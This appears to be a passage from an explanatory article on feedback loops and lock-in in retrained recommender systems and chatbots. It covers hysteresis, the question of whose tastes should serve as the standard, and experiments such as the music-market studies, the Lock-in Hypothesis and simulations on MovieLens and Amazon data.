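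This method also climbs in small steps. Chen and Huang assume that an entropy penalty outweighs the response of the environment. Under that assumption, any policy where the slope is zero maximizes the penalized reward, so there are no lower peaks to get stuck on. In the two-item recommender, their condition requires a penalty strength of about 1.7, and the best penalized policy then gives A 48% of recommendations and earns a reward of only 0.70. A strength of 0.19 would be enough to remove the peak near "all A", and the operator would end with 3% for A and a reward of 0.88.

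### Removing the worse equilibrium

An operator who keeps retraining in the ordinary way can also leave the stable point by adding a penalty, though keeping the penalty in place lowers reward. Because of hysteresis, the penalty can be temporary. The quadratic penalty with λ = 0.25 brings A's share down from 1 to 0.64 in three rounds. The operator can then remove the penalty, because 0.64 is already in the basin of "all B". This works because the penalty pulls towards an even split, where B happens to be ahead.

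Under Hardt's rescaling, models near the reversed ranking move away from it as long as all items receive the same feedback. With a signal of strength 1 and feedback of strength 2, a model one degree away from the exact reversal comes within ten degrees of the correct ranking in at most 18 rounds.

Adding records that the system has not influenced can also remove an equilibrium, if the operator has enough of them. Suppose the operator of the recommender with memory adds records from people whose habit is an even mixture of A and B. B leads by 0.1 among these outsiders, while A leads by 0.2 among the platform's own users at "all A". The combined records favour B only if outsiders supply more than two thirds of them. If most people already use the platform, such outsiders may be hard to find. Current users would also receive B while they still prefer A, so the operator would bear the same temporary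 loss as before.

### When the metric gives no reason to leave

All of these methods need a measure by which the other outcome is better. Satisfaction with recommendations may not provide one if people come to like what they see. Dean and Morgenstern prove that in their model a platform can maximize users' ratings almost trivially, by finding an item that the user likes at all and continuing to recommend it. The total shortfall from a perfect rating then stays below a fixed amount, however long the platform continues.

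For the earlier user whose taste starts 80 degrees from an item, the average liking over 1,000 recommendations is 0.987 out of 1. For an item 30 degrees from the same starting taste, the average is 0.999. Recommending the first item changes the user's taste by 80 degrees and recommending the second changes it by 30, but a platform that compared the averages would find a difference of about 1%, which noise in real ratings could easily hide.

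Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose a second measure, which compares the user's current taste with the original one. On this measure, the first item scores close to 0.17 in the long run and the second close to 0.87. They also construct an algorithm that scores well on the second measure if the platform knows the user's original taste and has a sufficiently varied catalogue.

### Whose tastes should count

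An operator who moves users from A to B changes their tastes a second time. Whether this is a correction or just another manipulation depends on whose preferences serve as the standard.

One answer is the preferences people had before the system influenced them. Dean and Morgenstern take this view by treating unchanged tastes as a goal. They cite critics of recommenders based on reinforcement learning, who argue that designers should explicitly aim to avoid manipulation. The argument for this position is that a platform that has trained people to like its recommendations should not be able to cite their satisfaction as proof that it served them well, whereas their original tastes are at least independent of the platform.

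Recommendation research usually optimizes predicted ratings or viewing time, which instead reflect the preferences people have now. This is also defensible. Original tastes came from earlier media, advertising and upbringing, so they are not obviously more authentic. People are often glad to have acquired a taste. And an operator that set current preferences aside would be overriding the wishes of its present users, who would have to sit through recommendations they do not yet enjoy.

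In the model of tastes as directions, returning to an earlier taste is worse by one of the two standards and better by the other. Suppose a user's taste has moved 60 degrees to match the platform's favourite item, and the catalogue also contains an item that matches the original taste. About 24 recommendations of that second item would bring the user to within ten degrees of where they began. Measured by the user's liking at each moment, the return loses about 4.5 points in total and never makes them up, because the user was already fully satisfied. Measured by the original taste, the user starts at 0.5 and the return brings a lasting gain of nearly 0.5 per recommendation.

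A third possibility is to compare how satisfied people end up, which favours B in the two-item recommender by 0.9 to 0.8. But each group prefers what it has. Users accustomed to A would rate A at 0.8 and B at 0.6, and users accustomed to B would rate B at 0.9 and A at 0.5. Comparing final rewards can also conflict with users' original tastes. Users who began with h = 0.5 preferred B, so both standards support moving them to B. Those who began with h = 0.8 preferred A by 0.74 to 0.66, so an operator who moved them to B for the higher final reward would be acting against both their original and their present tastes.

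The original taste may also be impossible to recover. After 100 recommendations, the user who started 80 degrees from an item is about 0.02 degrees from it. That difference is the only trace of the original taste in the user's current behaviour, and no realistic set of ratings could measure it. An operator who wants to use the original taste as the standard needs records from before the system took effect.

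The operator could partly avoid the problem by fitting a separate model to new users, who have no acquired habit to undo, while still recommending to existing users what they now like. In the two-item recommender, new users with an even habit would rate B at 0.75 and A at 0.65, so the separate model would settle at "all B" without any initial loss. It would also shape their tastes from the first recommendation, as the old model did for earlier users.

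## What experiments and deployed systems show

An experimenter can test whether a real system has several stable points by running it from different starts and checking whether the runs end in different places (divergence). If they do, the experimenter then has to remove whatever drove the runs apart and check whether they stay apart (persistence).

Many studies report other findings, such as a fall in diversity or a self-reinforcing trend, which do not imply a second stable point. In the two-item recommender with a quadratic penalty of λ = 0.35, an operator who starts at an even split sees B gain share in every round until nobody receives A. Diversity disappears and the trend reinforces itself, but an operator who starts at "all A" also ends at "all B".

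In a short experiment, slow convergence can also look like path dependence. If each monthly retraining reduces the gap between two runs by 5%, 29% of the gap remains after two years, even though the runs will eventually merge. Runs can also diverge and stay apart when every model is stable under retraining, because retraining then doesn't undo any change. To establish that there are separate basins, an experimenter would need to find that a small change fades while a larger one lasts.

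### Parallel music markets

The best-known test of divergence used people and no machine learning. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the song and band names. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

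In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. In the second, participants who saw download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more conspicuous.

Salganik and colleagues measured how far the worlds diverged by averaging the difference in each song's share of downloads across every pair of worlds. For comparison, they randomly split the independent participants, who had seen no download counts, into two halves a thousand times and measured the same difference. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and the differences were larger still in the second version. Downloads were also more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than among the independent participants. The songs that independent participants liked best rarely did badly, and those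 they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

This is strong evidence of divergence, because the worlds had the same songs, the same starting counts and interchangeable participants. The differences came from who happened to arrive first and what they liked. It is weaker evidence that the differences persist. The researchers recruited many people so that each world could reach a reasonably steady state, but a song's share of all downloads to date becomes steadier anyway as downloads accumulate. Once a world has 1,000 downloads, one more changes a song's share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. New listeners could be drifting back towards the better songs while the cumulative shares barely moved. A song's share of recent downloads would be a better measure of persistence.

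This experiment did not involve retraining a model. In the second version, earlier choices determined the order of the songs in the column, much as they would in a recommender that always promotes the current favourite, but no algorithm inferred what people wanted. Salganik and colleagues add that participants could take part only once and could not discuss the songs, and they expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets.

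A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), came closer to testing persistence. It inverted the song popularity that participants saw, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits and vice versa, then tracked what 12,207 participants listened to and downloaded. The ranking was inverted only once, so later downloads could either confirm the false ranking or undo it.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports that the false popularity of most songs became real over time, but the inversion did not sustain itself across the whole market, partly because the best songs recovered. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall. The recovery of the best songs suggests that quality was a stable signal, strong enough to correct the largest errors. For songs in the middle, where quality differed less, the experiment can't show whether the change was permanent or slowly reversing.

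The sociological article *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option could recover from being the choice of a small minority and take the lead. Many people follow the majority, but some choose the better option regardless, and their choices give others a reason to do the same.

Whether this happens depends on how many people resist. Suppose that a share r of people always choose the better option, and that the rest follow its current popularity p along the S-shaped curve p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). If r is 15%, the better option takes over only if its share starts above 37.5%, and can otherwise remain stuck at 20%. Once r exceeds about 17%, the lower stable point disappears and the better option takes over from any starting share. The climb is slow near this threshold. With r at 20% and a starting share of 10%, the better option reaches about 33% after five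 rounds and passes 50% only in the tenth. An experimenter who stopped after five rounds could mistake this slow climb for lock-in.

### Beliefs that circulate between people and a language model

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop between chatbots and their users. Language models learn beliefs from human data and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them, and the next models learn from those users. The paper proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. It supports the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

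In the mathematical model, one language model and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person takes a noisy measurement, then combines all their own measurements so far with the language model's latest estimate. The language model combines the people's estimates. It weights each person's evidence by λ₁, and each person weights the language model's evidence by λ₂. A weight of one means taking the other's stated confidence at face value.

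The mistake is double counting. A person treats the language model's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains that person's own earlier measurements. Each time old evidence travels from the people to the language model and back, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is below one, the recycled evidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above one, the recycled evidence grows exponentially, and new measurements can never catch up because they add only a fixed amount per round. With 100 people, this number reaches one when the weight on each side is 0.1. Qiu and colleagues simulated 15 runs at each of three values of this number. At 0.9 the runs converged on the truth, at 1.0 they also converged on the truth but with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong value.

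"Wrong" here means only that the final estimate is not exactly right. At 1.1, a measurement's influence falls by a factor of 1.1 for each round trip of delay, so the final estimate depends on roughly the first 42 rounds, however long the process continues. With 100 people, that is about 4,200 measurements, and the typical error is less than 2% of the error in a single one. With full trust on both sides (λ₁ = λ₂ = 1), the estimate depends on the first round or two, and its typical error is up to about 10% of a single measurement's. The theorem therefore allows lock-in to a belief that is very nearly true. The danger would be greater if the early measurements shared a bias, because averaging many of them would not remove it.

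The condition also depends on how the language model pools people's evidence. If the model gave each of 100 people a weight of 1/100, the system would cross the threshold only when people trusted the model more than they trusted themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that fact-checking and sources of knowledge independent of users work against lock-in.

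Above the threshold, the mathematical model shows both divergence and persistence. But its possible final beliefs form a continuum with no basins of attraction, because disturbing someone's belief would shift the shared estimate slightly and permanently.

In the simulation, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consult. The topics were four contested questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the authority read everyone's stated belief and broadcast a summary, and the 100 agents revised their beliefs in response. A second language model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds the agents had converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic, including one where they had started evenly divided.

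Qiu and colleagues found this convergence in eight runs, on different topics and from different initial beliefs. The runs show that diversity collapses reliably, but showing divergence would require the same topic to end near 0.9 from one start and near 0.1 from another. If a topic always ends at the same extreme, the simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1-Nano is biased toward that extreme and the initial beliefs do not matter. The setup also can't test persistence against new evidence, because none enters the simulation, though the researchers want to address this in later work. They did not retrain any model either, and instead gave the authority the group's beliefs in its prompt.

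### Diversity after new GPT versions

The third part of the study uses WildChat, a public dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated, extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest, and grouped them into nested clusters. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

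The diversity measure is based on the size of the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If the two usually have little in common, this cluster is most of the tree and diversity is close to 1. If every pair fell within a cluster holding 1% of all concepts, diversity would be about 0.7.

The researchers then tested whether the trend in diversity bends downwards on the day the website switched to a new GPT version. They reasoned that most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend points to the switch. On the main measure, they found such a bend at all three switches they could study, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. For the second GPT-3.5-turbo switch, most of the alternative measures gave no clear result.

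They also followed the most active 1% of users, about 1,700 people, and controlled for who the users were, what language they wrote in and how long they had been using the site. Version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, the p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have moved different kinds of work to the two models, although they doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden topics. They consider the evidence preliminary and are not certain why diversity drops after new versions.

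One rival explanation is that a new version differs from the old one in more than its newer human data. It may refuse more requests, give more uniform answers or be better at tasks that attract a different kind of conversation. Any of these differences could change what people write from the day of the switch, even if the developer had trained the new version on the same human data as the old one. Testing a version trained that way would help isolate the loop's effect. A change in what people ask a chatbot also may not reflect a change in what they believe.

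WildChat's main limitation for testing whether there are several stable points is that it records a single history. No second population used a different first version, so the data cannot show divergence. The effect on individual users lasts beyond the switch, but the new version, which may be causing it, also stays in place. If the website had gone back to the old version and diversity had not recovered, that would have been evidence of persistence.

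### Recommenders simulated from opposite starts

The clearest demonstration of both divergence and persistence in a recommender is a simulation in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015). The simulation started from 82,520 real film ratings by 943 users of the website MovieLens and 54,093 by 1,014 Netflix customers. At each step, every simulated user dropped the oldest film from their record and added a new one. In the basic version, they always took the new film from a list of 20 recommendations, and the next recommendations depended on the updated records.

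The recommender scored films by their similarity to those a user already had. A parameter θ controlled how much it corrected for popularity, from θ = 0, which favours popular films, to θ = 1, which favours obscure ones. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all films are equally popular and approaches 1 if a single film gets all the attention. The table shows where the simulations settled when they started from the real data.

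| Data | Gini in the original ratings | After repeated use with θ = 0 | After repeated use with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Netflix | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Zeng and colleagues then started from each of these end states and changed the setting. Switching to θ = 0 from the evenly spread state brought concentration all the way up, but switching to θ = 1 from the concentrated state brought it only part of the way down. At least in the simulation, the recommender therefore showed hysteresis, since the same setting led to different end states depending on its history, and some of the concentration produced by θ = 0 remained after that setting was removed.

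The likely mechanism is that a film that loses its last viewer has no data linking it to other films, so a recommender based on similarity can no longer suggest it. In support of this explanation, even θ = 1 led to high concentration when the researchers deleted many of the ratings before starting, because films with only a few links soon lost them all. In principle, this kind of lock-in could be remedied simply by showing the lost films to some users again. The researchers also found hysteresis when users sometimes chose for themselves, with a small chance of picking films that had no viewers left.

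The main objection is that the simulated users had no lasting tastes. They picked from the list according to rank, and the average MovieLens user had only 88 films on record, so after 88 steps almost nothing remained of what real people had liked. This makes it less surprising that history mattered. Zeng and colleagues also ran a version meant to preserve some of this information and found that repeated recommendation still increased concentration, but that does not by itself show that hysteresis would persist if users had lasting tastes.

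They also report that popularity became more unequal over time on Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens themselves. This agrees with the simulation, but such a trend could equally lead to a single stable point. There was also no similar platform without recommendations to compare against.

Lankireddy and colleagues modelled recommendations that change what people like. They followed three users with different initial tastes in a catalogue of three items, two of them unrelated and the third halfway between. All three users ended with the same taste at an exploitation level of 7, but with different tastes when the level was raised to 8 and nothing else changed.

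A small change in one setting can thus determine whether the starting point matters. The general theorem is little help in locating that change, since for these three items it guarantees a single outcome only at exploitation levels below 1. Independence from the starting point is not obviously better for users, because the system erases the differences in what three people wanted at level 7 but preserves some of them at level 8. The analysis is entirely theoretical, and applying it to a platform would require measuring how fast real tastes change and how strongly the platform exploits its predictions.

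### Monthly retraining on shopping and music data

Later simulations model retraining more realistically. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated eight kinds of recommender, from simple similarity scores to neural networks, and retrained each every month for two simulated years. They used purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and music-listening records from 366 Last.fm users. At each choice, a simulated user either picked from 20 recommendations or chose independently, and the probability of following the recommendations ranged from 0 to 100%. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 400 runs.

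The "paradox" in the title refers to some earlier studies' finding that recommenders broaden what each person consumes but concentrate consumption across all users. Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the broadening appears only when one compares final results across levels of reliance on the recommender. When they held reliance fixed and followed the runs over time, individual consumption became less diverse in every case.

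Collective concentration depended on the recommender and the type of product. On the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient under the SpectralCF recommender ended at 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. The differences were much smaller on the Last.fm data. On both datasets, concentration rose more slowly over time, which suggests that the system was approaching a fixed point.

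The decline in individual diversity is difficult to attribute to the recommender, because Barlacchi and colleagues report it at every level of reliance on it, including zero. Simulated users who chose independently also favored popular items and items they had bought before, so their own habits could narrow their choices.

The measure may contribute too. It compares how often a user has consumed each item in their history, and if it counts the whole history to date, as its definition suggests, it can rise even when behaviour does not change. For example, if someone always buys coffee half the time and something new the other half, their Gini coefficient is 0 after two purchases, 0.41 after 20 and 0.49 after 200.

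The simulations do not test whether a recommender's starting point matters, because all five runs for each combination began from the same records and differed only by chance. Every retraining also included those original records, even after the researchers began to discard other data more than twelve months old, and keeping them should make it harder for runs to diverge. A proper test would need only a small change to the setup, such as training SpectralCF for the first year, replacing it with a recommender that spreads attention more evenly, and comparing the result with a run that used the second recommender throughout. The researchers have published their code, so others could do this without access to a platform.

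### Tests on live platforms

The closest test of persistence in a deployed system comes from Luo and colleagues' study of a short-video platform. The platform boosted sleep reminder videos for randomly chosen users, later withdrew the boost, and kept updating the recommender. The effect on use outlasted the boost by several weeks, which shows that past interventions can still affect the system after they end. It doesn't show that the system has a second stable point, because a system with only one could also take that long to return to it.

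Other field experiments mainly test whether recommendations narrow or polarize what people see. Those that Qiu and colleagues review have conflicting results, and systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion. Even a clear answer would not show whether a platform with a different history would have reached a different outcome.

The usual platform experiment, which temporarily gives two groups of users different treatments, is not designed to answer that question. If data from both groups train the same model, there is only one training history to observe. The design of the music experiment would work better. An operator could divide users into separate groups, train a model for each group on that group's data alone, and give some groups a different launch campaign. After the campaigns, all groups would follow the same retraining rule. Varying the length of the campaigns would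 show whether the effects of short ones fade while those of longer ones last.

Such an experiment needs enough groups as well as enough users. If each group has a one in three chance of reaching the less common outcome, eight groups with the same start would all reach the more common one only about 4% of the time. If the chance is one in 20, none of the eight would reach the less common outcome about two-thirds of the time. The experiment also has to run long enough for initial differences to fade. If the gap shrinks by 5% a month, as in the earlier example, nine tenths of an initial difference would take almost four years to fade, and the operator would have to keep the groups' data separate and the retraining rule unchanged throughout.
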